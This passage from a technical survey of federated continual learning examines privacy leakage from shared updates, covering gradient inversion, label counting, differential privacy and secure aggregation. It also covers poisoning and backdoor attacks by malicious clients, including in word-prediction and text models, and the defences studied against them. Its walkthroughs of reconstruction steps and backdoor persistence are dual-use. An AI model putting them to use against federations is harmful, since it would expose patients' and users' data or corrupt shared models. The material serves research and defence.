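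Li and colleagues justify their memory limits partly by price, since storage costs about eight times as much per gigabyte on an iPhone as on a computer's solid-state drive. This argument is weak for small images, because a thousand uncompressed CIFAR images take about 3 MB, while the ResNet-18 that each client already holds takes about 45 MB. The stronger reason to avoid replay with small images is that a client may not be allowed to keep the data. Storage does become a constraint with large images such as medical scans.

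### Hospitals, traffic, industry and phones

HERO includes one test without images. Its model predicts 128 laboratory assay results from a molecule's structure, and the tasks are groups of molecules with different chemical scaffolds. The measure is average precision, which suits assays where positive results are rare. With five groups, FedAvg scored 22.4% and MOTION, a method designed for graphs, scored 25.6%. With 25 groups, they scored 19.2% and 22.8%, and forgetting roughly doubled for both. MOTION's lead of about three points is similar to the best methods' lead on images in the resource study.

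The survey by Li and colleagues collects applications outside the standard benchmarks. The examples below used recorded data, often with simulated clients, so they test whether a method can learn from realistic data but not how well it works when devices drop out or labels arrive late.

The medical examples have the clearest measurements. One study simulated seven hospitals with 920 MRI cases of patients with brain metastases. The hospitals passed a model from one to the next without a central server, using synaptic intelligence to preserve what it had learned at earlier hospitals. After repeated passes, the model found 91.4% of the metastases, about as many as a model trained on pooled data, with fewer than one false alarm per scan. In another study, software agents learned to locate anatomical landmarks in the brain scans of 285 patients, with an average error of 7.81 mm. The agents shared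 stored training experience, so this result doesn't apply to hospitals that can't share such records. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* measured the trade-offs between forgetting, generalisation and privacy on public chest X-ray collections, not in clinical use.

Outside medicine, one project used readings taken every 15 minutes by 127 traffic sensors in Madrid to predict short-term traffic. The survey reports that it cut energy use by 87% but doesn't name the baseline. In industry, a method that updates an existing model with new factory data diagnosed bearing faults more accurately than FedAvg on a public set of vibration recordings. In network monitoring, a method for identifying types of internet traffic improved detection accuracy by 3.1% and needed up to 73% fewer rounds, also on recorded data.

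The closest evidence for phones is still the Alexa study by Dupuy and colleagues, described earlier. They measured the language model's accuracy on stored transcripts, but not the battery use, training time or dropouts that would determine whether the same procedure works on people's devices.

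## What shared updates reveal about private data

The comparisons so far measured accuracy, but hospitals and phone owners put up with the extra trouble of federated learning because their data never leave the device. This doesn't guarantee privacy, though people often assume it does. Clients still send numbers computed from their data, and in some methods those numbers reveal a good deal about the data.

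### Who might be watching

The server is in the best position to infer private data from shared updates. Under plain FedAvg, it receives each client's new weights separately and can subtract the weights it sent out to get that client's update. An *honest-but-curious* server follows the procedure and only analyses what it receives. A *malicious* server alters the model it sends out so that the clients' updates reveal more.

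Other clients receive only averages, but when few clients participate, one can sometimes work out what another returned. In the one-parameter example, the average was 5 and client A had returned 4, so A could calculate that B had returned 6. With hundreds of clients, the same subtraction gives A only the average of everyone else's values, which reveals little about any one of them.

People who only use the finished model see the least, since they have access only to its answers and sometimes its weights. But nobody vets them, and they can keep every version they download.

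### From a gradient back to an input

Suppose a client trains on one image with the feature vector $h$. In the last layer, each class $c$ has a vector of weights and a constant (the *bias*) that the layer adds to the score. Let $p_c$ be the model's probability for the class, and let $y_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the bias is $p_c-y_c$, and the gradient for the weights is $(p_c-y_c)\,h$. With $h=(2,1)$ and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the client's gradients are:

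| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weights | (−1.6, −0.8) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |

Only the correct class has a negative bias gradient, so the server can identify the label. Dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives $(2,1)$, the exact features. If the network's first layer has the same form, the same division gives the image.

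With a batch of images the gradients add up, and the division yields only a mixture. The labels hold up better. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, review methods that count the images of each class by rearranging the bias formula:

$$\text{number of images of class } c \;=\; \sum_i p_{i,c} \;-\; \sum_i (\text{bias gradient of image } i).$$

Suppose a batch has 32 images and the model gives each one a probability of about 0.01 for a rare disease, which adds up to 0.32. If the gradients for that disease's bias sum to −1.68, the batch contains two cases. The server has to estimate the 0.32, but any sensible estimate for a rare disease is close to zero, so rounding gives the right count.

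To recover images from a deeper network, an attacker usually searches for them:

1. The server starts from random pixels.
2. It computes the gradient that these fake images would produce in the model it sent out.
3. It changes the pixels to bring this gradient closer to the client's, usually with a penalty that favours smooth pictures, and repeats.

ECoral clients do nearly the same thing when they condense their own images into a few synthetic ones. A refinement searches the outputs of a pretrained image generator instead of all possible pixel values.

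### Does this work in realistic training?

The best-known demonstrations used a case that is easy for the attacker, in which the client computes one gradient on a small batch and sends it. In FedAvg, the client takes many steps, each starting from different weights, and sends their sum. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured how this affects two of the strongest attacks. The table shows the perceptual distance between the original and reconstructed images. Du and colleagues consider reconstructions with a distance above 0.1 unrecognisable.

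| Local training steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CIFAR-10 images, search over pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| Four CIFAR-10 images, search with a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| Eight CIFAR-100 images, search over pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| Eight CIFAR-100 images, search with a generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

All the attacks had failed after four training steps. Even attackers who knew the client's batch size and other settings failed once the client had trained on several small batches. The attacks also needed images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and they worked only early in training. Even a reasonably good reconstruction could miss important details. One showed the outline of a clock but not the time. Clients could also defend themselves easily without losing accuracy, for example by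 rounding their updates to fewer digits.

Zhu and co-authors tried nine attacks in realistic federated training and found that none could effectively recover client data. The most successful one required the server to insert two extra layers in front of the model, which damaged training.

This is good evidence that an honest server can't easily recover photographs from clients that train for a long time on plenty of data, but weaker evidence for privacy in general. Du and co-authors did not test malicious servers, arguing that clients could easily notice a tampered model. A hospital with its own engineers might notice, but a phone usually runs training software written by the company that operates the server.

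An attacker may not need to reconstruct an image. Someone who already has a candidate record can compute its contribution and check whether that fits the update, which is much easier than searching all possible images. Du and co-authors also prove that different inputs can give the same gradient once the data contain more numbers than the model has weights. This limit on reconstruction seldom applies. For example, 64 colour images of 128 by 128 pixels contain about 3 million numbers, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

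Learning from a stream of tasks can also make private data easy to reconstruct from updates again. Du and co-authors assume that a client holds thousands of examples or more. With only 50 images per client and task, as in the earlier CIFAR-100 example, one pass over the data in a single batch is only one training step. Some continual methods send exact gradients by design. FedGRIT does this in every round for the stored examples of every old task, with no local steps to obscure the gradients. GLFC even depends on reconstruction, because its proxy server can use the rebuilt images only to the extent that they resemble their class.

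### What a stream of tasks adds

Anyone who keeps successive versions of a model can compare them. FedSpace's server moves a stored class prototype a tenth of the way towards the clients' new average. A client that has the prototype from before and after can reverse this:

$$\text{new average} = \text{old prototype} + 10\times(\text{updated prototype} - \text{old prototype}).$$

Suppose a class prototype is updated by giving the new average a weight of 0.1 and the old prototype a weight of 0.9. If the prototype moves from 2.0 to 2.3 in some feature, the new average was 5.0. If only one hospital reported that class in that round, 5.0 is that hospital's own average. *Lifelong DP* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that the privacy loss from each released version adds to the losses from earlier ones.

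The list of classes a shared model can output can reveal private data. Suppose ten clinics share a model that can answer "healthy" or "type 1 diabetes", and after an update it can also answer "type 2". Any user now knows that at least one clinic has a patient with type 2 diabetes. For a rare disease in a small region, that may be enough to identify the person. *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the diabetes example to show that an attacker who knows all but one record can tell with certainty whether the last one was in the training data. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the list of classes.

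The server can often tell which client has the new class, because a client's updates only push down the scores of classes it lacks. Restricted softmax, a remedy for absent classes, makes a client's data easier to infer. At its extreme setting, the weights for absent classes don't change at all, so the server can see exactly which classes are present.

Replay keeps records exposed for longer. A hospital that would have deleted its scans when a study ended may keep 50 of them for years, where a thief or careless administrator can reach them. Tobaben and co-authors add that such storage can conflict with data-protection rules that require organisations to keep as little data as possible for as short a time as possible.

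Closed-form methods involve no local steps, so the sceptics' main argument doesn't apply to them. Each column of $C$ sums the feature vectors of one class, so a client with a single example of the class sends that example's feature vector. The backbone is often public, and the server knows the fixed random mapping, so an attacker with a photograph of a suspected patient can run it through the same network and look for a match. Deleting a record can also reveal it, because someone has to supply its exact contribution, including its features, to subtract it from the sums.

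### Do generators and feature statistics add risk?

Babakniya and colleagues argue that MFCL adds no privacy risk beyond FedAvg's. The LANDER and HGP papers make similar claims for their methods, though the three cases differ.

The argument is mostly right for MFCL. The server trains its generator from the shared model alone, so anyone who has the weights could train the same generator. But MFCL saves an attacker the effort, since every client receives the trained generator. In one of the attacks that Zhu and co-authors tested, a client trains a generator against the shared model to imitate classes held by other clients, which is very close to what MFCL's server does on purpose.

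MFCL's generator relies on the means and spreads stored in the normalisation layers. Du and co-authors consider access to these a strong advantage for an attacker, because clients don't normally have to send them. A federation that uses MFCL must either share them or lose about nine points of accuracy, as the ablation showed. If all the data in a class comes from one person, such as samples of one writer's handwriting, typical images of the class are also typical of that person's data.

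LANDER also sends every client the text anchors, which include a representation of a new disease's name. This seems avoidable, since replacing the names with numbers lowered LANDER's score by only 2.5 points. Even with numbers, clients could still tell that a new class had arrived.

The privacy claim is hardest to defend for HGP, where each client sends the mean and variance of every feature for each of its classes. FedAvg clients don't send these statistics. If a client has only one image of a class, the mean is that image's feature vector and the variance is zero. With two images, the mean and variance determine both values of every feature. For example, a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 give the values 3 and 7. The server can't tell from these statistics which value belongs to which image, but it can easily check whether a candidate image matches. With hundreds of images per class, the statistics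 reveal much less about any one of them. HGP also relies on keeping each client's statistics separate, so they can't be combined into a safer total before the server sees them.

### Hiding individual updates in a sum

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the total of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A's value is 4, B's is 6 and the random number is 17, A sends 21 and B sends −11. The server adds them to get 10 and divides by two to get 5, the same average as before. Real protocols also have to handle clients that drop out before their random numbers cancel. Du and co-authors note that cryptographic protection often requires heavy computation or communication.

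This works only for methods in which the server needs only a sum, such as FedAvg, MFCL and FOT. The matrices $G$ and $C$ also simply add up, but FedRAN's compressed version of $G$ doesn't, so FedRAN loses this protection in exchange for using less bandwidth.

The total can still reveal a single person's data. If only one patient in the federation has a disease, the disease's column in the pooled $C$ is that patient's feature vector, however well the protocol hides individual contributions. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop anyone from comparing totals over time, and it prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for sabotage, which the next section covers.

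### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can infer from a released result, including a sum. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $A$ be a randomised procedure, such as training with added noise. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

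The number $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance of failure, such as one in 100,000. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the result depends on any one record. Suppose an attacker is initially 50% sure that someone's record was in the data. If we ignore $\delta$, the result can raise that to at most 62% if $\varepsilon=0.5$, 73% if $\varepsilon=1$ and 98% if $\varepsilon=4$. At $\varepsilon=10$ the limit is 99.995%, so it guarantees almost no protection.

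A client usually makes training differentially private by limiting each example's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise to the sum. The noise must be large enough to mask one gradient of that length. Anything computed from the noisy result alone keeps the same guarantee, including a generator trained using only a differentially private model.

The same method can protect the feature sums. Tobaben and co-authors scale each feature vector to length 1, add it to its class's sum, and then add noise to every feature. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4, so across 768 features the noise vector has a length of about 110. This hides one patient's contribution, which has length 1. The sum for a class with 500 similar images has a length close to 500 and remains usable, but the noise overwhelms the sum for a class with ten images.

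The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. A guarantee for a single radiograph protects a patient with three radiographs only about a third as well, because the three values of $\varepsilon$ add up. When the clients are phones, designers often want the guarantee to cover everything a client contributes, which requires more noise.

### Hiding which classes exist

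Copying the list of classes from the data violates differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$. If "type 2" is on the list only when a certain patient is included, the probability of releasing a model that includes this class is 1 with the patient and 0 without. The inequality then becomes $1\le e^\varepsilon\times 0+\delta$, which no useful $\delta$ satisfies. Tobaben and co-authors show that the same problem arises if a system releases a model only when there are new data, since a missing release reveals that nobody had any. For example, a clinic that sends an update only in months with a new case reveals which months had one.

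One proposed remedy is to add noise to the number of examples in each class and announce the class only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-7}$, the proposed formula gives a threshold of 16. A class with ten examples is announced less than once in 1,000 attempts, and one with 20 is announced about 99% of the time. The rule therefore protects patients with a rare disease by keeping the disease out of the model, which may defeat the purpose of the update. Ten hospitals with two cases each could reach 20 only by pooling their counts before applying the threshold.

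The alternative is to fix the list in advance from public knowledge, such as the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases. The system then moves examples whose labels aren't on the list into a broader category or discards them. Tobaben and co-authors found that unused labels did no further harm, even when the list was 1,000 times as long as necessary. The drawback at $\varepsilon=1$ is that the system has to add noise to every class's sum in every task, whether or not the class occurred. After ten tasks, the noise is about three times as large as if the system had updated the sum once. A public list seems to us the better choice for hospitals, except for the small cases it can't name, because rare classes most need hiding.

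### The privacy budget over many tasks

Suppose each of 20 tasks has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon=0.5$. If the same people contribute data to every task, the losses add up to $20\times0.5=10$. If each person's data appear in only one task, the total stays at 0.5, because adding or removing a person changes only one of the 20 datasets. For a patient whose data appear in three tasks, the total is 1.5. The same noise can therefore give strong protection or almost none, depending on how many tasks include the same person's data. Phone users return all the time, and hospital patients often do too, especially those with chronic illnesses.

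An operator could instead fix the total at 0.5 and divide it across 20 tasks, but each task would then get only 0.025, which requires a lot of noise. The operator would also have to know the number of tasks in advance, which is impossible when the stream is open-ended.

Replay undermines the favourable case. If a client stores someone's record in task 1 and trains on it again in every later task, that person has in effect taken part in all of them. Lai and co-authors set out to prevent this with *Lifelong DP*, which requires a single fixed $\varepsilon$ for all released versions, however many tasks follow. Their algorithm works like this:

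1. It draws random noise once and adds a scaled copy of it to every example in a task, along with further noise inside the network.
2. It divides the noisy data into fixed batches that never overlap, so that each example belongs to only one.
3. After each task, it keeps one batch for replay.
4. In later tasks, it compares the gradient from the new data with the gradient from a stored batch, and removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the stored one.

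Lai and co-authors argue that rereading a stored batch uses no more of the privacy budget, because the noise is added to the data before training starts. The guarantee still requires that each example belong to only one task. We also doubt the part of the proof that treats the noisy dataset as already private. If every example in a task receives the same noise, subtracting one noisy example from another cancels it, so the stored batches wouldn't be safe to publish. Tobaben and co-authors classify this memory as not differentially private. They also object that the definition covers only people who appear once and doesn't allow a $\delta$.

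### How much accuracy the noise costs

| Study | Setting | What $\varepsilon$ protects | Result with noise | Reference without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong DP | 20 digit tasks, trained in one place | One example, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 47.7% accuracy | About 71% |
| Private replay for text | Four news topics, 20 clients | One client's replay summaries, $\varepsilon=4$ | 62.1% accuracy | 63.5%, from a different method |
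| Hospital imaging | Three tasks, four simulated hospitals | One radiograph, "single-digit" $\varepsilon$ | AUROC 85.9 or 84.6 | 86.2 |

Lai and co-authors made their 20 tasks by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way each time. Noise lowered their method's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and the gap grew as tasks accumulated. Dividing the privacy budget over the tasks instead gave 10.4% accuracy, no better than guessing. On four tasks using phone sensor data from 116 people, noise lowered accuracy by only one point at $\varepsilon=0.2$, from 62.3% to 61.3%. However, this $\varepsilon$ covers a single example, and each person supplied data for three months, so the protection for a whole person is much weaker. None of these experiments was federated.

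In *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Sharma (2026) replay features of sentences instead of the sentences themselves. Each client turns its texts into vectors with a frozen language model and privately fits four bell-shaped distributions to them. The clients don't list their distributions in a common order, so the server has to match them across clients. It calculates how likely 100 public Wikipedia sentences are under each distribution and groups the distributions with similar patterns. It then averages each group with added noise and draws replay examples from the result.

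On news articles, accuracy was 54.5% at $\varepsilon=1$, 62.1% at $\varepsilon=4$ and 64.4% at $\varepsilon=8$, so tightening the privacy guarantee from $\varepsilon=8$ to $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy by about ten points. The total loss from noise is unknown because the noise-free baseline is a different method, which the private method outperformed at $\varepsilon=8$.

The privacy guarantee covers the replay summaries but not the classifier updates, which the clients sent without noise. Shihab and colleagues state that a real system would have to protect those updates as well, and that the two privacy budgets would add up. The stated $\varepsilon$ is also hard to reconcile with the noise they list. By their formula, one round of averaging at the noise level listed for $\varepsilon=4$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.6, before any reduction for only 30% of clients taking part in each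 round, and training ran for 50 rounds per task. The true $\varepsilon$ is probably higher than stated unless the server released the summaries very rarely.

The loss in performance was smallest in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, where hospitals trained with noisy gradients and added noise to the importance estimates and prototype averages they sent. AUROC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. Moderate noise lowered AUROC by 0.3 points and raised forgetting from 2.0 to 2.2 points, while strong noise lowered AUROC by 1.6 points and raised forgetting to 3.0. Leaving out the protections against forgetting lowered AUROC far more, to 80.4.

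We are cautious about this result. The four hospitals were parts of one public collection, and training started from a pretrained network, which generally makes training with noise easier. The paper reports $\varepsilon$ only as typically "in the single-digit range", without giving a value for each noise level or specifying whether it covers one task or all three. Within that range, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 limits the attacker's certainty to 88%, while an $\varepsilon$ of 9 allows up to 99.99%.

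The guarantee also covers a single radiograph rather than a patient, and the collection has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, an average of more than three per patient. One simulated hospital specialised in follow-up studies. The hospital with the fewest images gets the least protection from the same amount of noise, because each of its images is more likely to be in any given training batch. According to the paper, the prototypes each hospital stores may still leak information, especially to someone who can query the model many times.

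## Malicious clients and the checking of a model that keeps changing

The previous section covered risks to clients, but a client can also be the attacker. *Poisoning* means corrupting a model through manipulated data or updates. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall. A *backdoor* leaves ordinary accuracy intact and causes an error only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a road-sign classifier might identify ordinary stop signs correctly but classify those with a small white square as yield signs.

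In a federation only the client can see its data, so nobody else can check it for mislabelled pictures, as they could with a central dataset. *DROP* (2025), a paper on one defence, gives this as the reason poisoned updates are harder to stop in federated training.

### The 2018 demonstration and the defences since

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can succeed by controlling only a few clients. The attacker controls those clients' data, training and returned weights, but not the server's averaging or anyone else's training. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight compromised ones (0.01%) were enough to make the model give the attacker's chosen word in half of the targeted cases. An attacker who could only manipulate training data needed 400. In other tests, one attacker taking part in one round brought backdoor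 accuracy to 100%, and the model stayed accurate on its normal task. The paper counts an attack as successful even if the backdoor works for only a single round. This is a reasonable criterion for a security flaw, but it gives little indication of how long the damage lasts.

Many defences replace the server's average with a rule that tolerates outliers. Suppose four honest clients return 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for one weight, and an attacker returns 50. The average is 10.84, but the median is 1.1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, also gives 1.1. Another rule, Krum, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. Other defences filter out suspicious updates before averaging, limit the size of each update, or add noise to the finished model.

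Aggregation rules such as Krum work best when honest updates resemble each other, but non-IID data make them differ. Bagdasaryan's group found that Krum made their attack stronger, and that limiting each participant's influence through differential privacy weakened the attack but reduced accuracy on the normal task. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that defences often have little effect when clients' data differ greatly or many clients are malicious.

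The published success rates of attacks and defences are hard to compare because studies differ in the number of attackers, how often the attackers take part and how much the clients' data vary. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list these differences in *BackFed*, a benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences. They also found programming errors, and one published attack became much weaker once they had corrected its code. Some of the defences require the server to hold clean data, which Dao and colleagues consider contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

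Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that most tests exaggerate the danger. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker who wants at least four of the 10 in nearly every round has to control about 70 clients. Chen's group therefore let attackers control only 1% to 10% of the clients, selected clients at random, and gave attackers no knowledge of honest clients' updates. They tested six backdoor attacks against plain FedAvg on images, text and tables. In idealised conditions, several attacks worked almost everywhere. In the realistic conditions, three of the six stayed weak on a table of hospital records, while several still succeeded on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On a table of shopping records, one attack succeeded only at a setting where ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an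 operator would notice.

The two studies disagree about whether an attacker can send greatly enlarged updates without being noticed. Bagdasaryan's group did so without reducing normal accuracy, whereas Chen's group found that accuracy fell markedly and left such attacks out of their realistic tests. Chen's group also used only 100 clients, so they didn't test the case of eight attackers among 80,000. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed offered a rule designed to resist poisoning, so most of the defences above have had little use outside research.

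### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

If the attacker in the median example were instead an honest hospital that had just started to see a new disease and returned 5, the median would still be 1.1. The new disease would not affect the model, because the median discards outlying values from any minority of clients, whether they are malicious or honest.

Filters that track clients over time have the same difficulty. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags clients whose reported loss jumps and gives them less weight for several rounds. But a client's loss also jumps when a new task begins. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on old data and 0.01 on a new class, the loss rises from about 0.1 to about 4.6. An honest client would then have less influence just when its updates contain new information. *GShield*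 (2025) compares updates with a learned profile of normal ones, and a profile learned before a new task can't include updates from that task.

A server with its own trusted data can test each update directly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only an honest server and one honest client. The method beat the median, the trimmed mean and Krum on three image datasets, against attackers who sent noise, reversed their updates or mislabelled their data. The tests did not include a stream of tasks. In a stream, the server's data would contain no examples of a new class, and a client that had begun to forget old classes while learning the new one would score badly on that data.

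The only attack experiments found on federated continual learning itself are in a bachelor's thesis, Trinh (2023), *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*. The clients learned CIFAR-100 as a sequence of ten tasks. Attackers controlled 20% of the clients, the clients had similar data, and the server used plain averaging. The table shows how much the attack lowered accuracy, averaged over all rounds.

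| What the malicious clients did | FedWeIT | EWC with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Sent random noise | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Trained on scrambled labels | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Trained on a different task from the one they reported | 10.2% | 15.1% |
| Pushed the model away from its old weights | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| Reversed their updates | 29.7% | 22.0% |
| Reversed their updates for all past tasks as well | 35.2% | 24.7% |

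The thesis calculates these percentages relative to the lower accuracy, so 35.2% means the model lost about a quarter of the accuracy it would have had. Trinh expects even simple filters to catch the reversed updates, but didn't test any defence. The backdoor results are hard to interpret, because the final model classified only about 4% to 5% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's answer on about 10% of the poisoned ones.

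The third row matters most here, because no filter can distinguish its malicious clients from honest ones using only their updates. A client that trains on a different task from the others is malicious in Trinh's experiment, but honest clients in HERO, the benchmark described earlier, do the same when their task orders differ.

Zhong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *SacFL*, try to distinguish ordinary changes in clients' data from attacks during federated continual learning. Each client watches for shifts in the output of the model's early layers and sends its model to the server if it detects one. The server then judges whether the new task is hostile, using the stored final layers from old tasks and public data resembling those tasks. If the server judges the task hostile, the client applies a local defence and the server switches to Krum until the next task. The server also does not store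 the hostile task's final layers. This method gives the server more information than an update alone, but the public data have to resemble the clients' data. Detection also runs on the client, so it suits an honest device that has received bad data better than one whose software the attacker controls.

### Backdoors in long training

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) defines a continual learner's problem as keeping old knowledge, adapting to new data and avoiding fitting corrupted labels, all at once. Long training makes it harder to avoid fitting corrupted labels. If 3 of 100 clients in every round are malicious and a filter catches 95% of their updates, on average 0.15 poisoned updates get through per round, or 1,800 over 12,000 rounds.

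Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this *backdoor leakage*. With 3% malicious clients and 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters, every existing defence they tried ended with a backdoor that worked almost every time. Their own defence, *shadow learning*, trains two models:

1. The main model learns from all clients without any filtering. It is accurate and up to date, but it may contain the backdoor.
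2. The server filters out suspicious clients and trains a second model, the shadow, on the remaining ones.
3. Training of the shadow stops early, before it can pick up the backdoor from the few poisoned updates that got through.
4. When the data for the class that the attacker wants to trigger change, the server starts a new shadow from scratch.
5. In use, the main model answers first. If its answer is that class, the shadow decides instead.

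The attackers in these tests choose their clients' data but follow the training procedure, so they have less power than Bagdasaryan's. They control a fixed share of the participants in every round, which is more than Chen's group considers realistic. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Data | Malicious share | Best older defence tested | Shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, similar clients | 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
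| Handwriting, similar clients | 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 45% | 88.9% | 18.7% |
| Handwriting, clients differ | 15% | 99.7% | 3.1% |
| Handwriting, clients differ | 45% | 100% | 11.1% |

The results depend on what clients reveal. In the main version, each client sends the average features of its examples of the suspected class. When the clients differed and sent only one average over all their data, the backdoor worked 57% to 74% of the time. Sending each example's features separately gave the best protection but the least privacy.

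The defence also kept working when Wang and colleagues made four of the classes ten times rarer partway through training, but they added no new classes. They distinguish their setting from continual learning because their model only has to suit the current data and needn't remember earlier tasks. If a new class first appeared at a single client, the server would have no other clients' examples to compare, so it could not use the filter to check whether that client was honest.

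Ordinary forgetting tends to erase a backdoor along with everything else the model learned at the time, so methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) studies an attacker who can manipulate only a small number of examples in early training data. Earlier attacks lost much of their effect as the model learned new classes, but the paper's own attack kept a high success rate to the end on every benchmark, because class-incremental models keep old knowledge in early layers that later training barely changes. The abstract and summary mention no federated test. The finding is still relevant to federated methods that freeze early layers or a whole backbone, as many described earlier do, because later training can't overwrite a backdoor hidden in frozen layers.

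Other methods could preserve poison more directly. A client that stores poisoned images trains on them again in every later task. Federated orthogonal training would protect the directions that poisoned inputs use along with all the others. In a closed-form classifier, a poisoned example stays in the sums $G$ and $C$ unless the server subtracts it, which it can do exactly if someone can identify the example and still has its features.

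An attacker can do harm without seeing the whole stream. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2026, presented at CoLLAs 2025), Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues studied attackers who can reach only the current task's data, with no access to the model or to other tasks. Standard image corruptions lowered both accuracy on old tasks and the ability to learn new ones. The abstract describes no federated experiments, but a malicious client in a federation has an advantage over these attackers because it receives the current model every time it takes part.

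### When a defence can work at all

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove limits for methods that hold the model near its old weights, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They assume an attacker who knows the current model and data and can alter the training data of some tasks. They sort attacks by how many tasks are poisoned, how large each manipulation can be, and whether the manipulations push the data in a consistent direction (a *shift*) or only add noise that averages to zero.

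| Poisoned tasks | Size of each manipulation | Kind | Guarantee that the model converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Limited | Shift | None possible |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Unlimited | Shift or noise | None possible |
| A fixed number, however long the stream | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Yes, with a check between tasks |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Limited | Noise only | Yes, and faster with a suitable penalty |

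"None possible" means that for some streams, no choice of penalty can guarantee convergence. In the first row, this is because a malicious shift can be statistically identical to a real change of task, so a penalty strong enough to block the attack would also stop the model from learning the new task. This is the same problem as with the median, which left out the new disease.

The check between tasks looks for unusually large changes in the weights. A large change alone doesn't show which task was poisoned, since an honest task may be correcting the damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's score therefore combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and goes back to the model before them. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, the remaining error is proportional to $K^2/T$,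 so for the same $T$, poisoning ten tasks instead of two leaves 25 times as much error.

In experiments with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the check detected every attack, and final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was close to that of a model that was never attacked. Accuracy alone did not clearly reveal the attacks. Replaying clean old examples also helped when attacks were rare, but it did worse than the penalty methods when attacks were frequent.

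This theory concerns a single learner. In a federation with a few permanent attackers, nearly every task would contain some poison. That would make the attack frequent, and frequent attacks can be defended against only if the noise is limited. But honest clients' data dilute the poison, which the theory doesn't model. The convergence proof for the check also assumes that one set of weights is right for all tasks, so it doesn't cover streams in which a new class legitimately requires a large change.

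### Inspecting updates that the server isn't allowed to see

Krum, the median, *GShield*, the checks in SacFL and shadow learning as Wang and colleagues tested it all require access to what individual clients send. Secure aggregation prevents such access by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to its sender. Operators who want to inspect updates have to accept the privacy risks described in the previous section. Many apparently do, since five of the nine industrial platforms in Chen's survey had no secure aggregation.

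Several compromises give the server some control without showing it each update:

- **Proofs about hidden updates.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can prove that its encrypted update is below a certain size without revealing it. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, include such proofs in their survey of defences. If the limit is 2 and 100 clients take part with equal weight, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.02 per round. The proof says nothing about the direction of the update, so small poisoned updates still pass.
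- **Robust averages computed from sums.** The server can approximate the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, through several rounds of secure sums. Wang's group included this method in their tests, and the backdoor still worked every time on handwriting.
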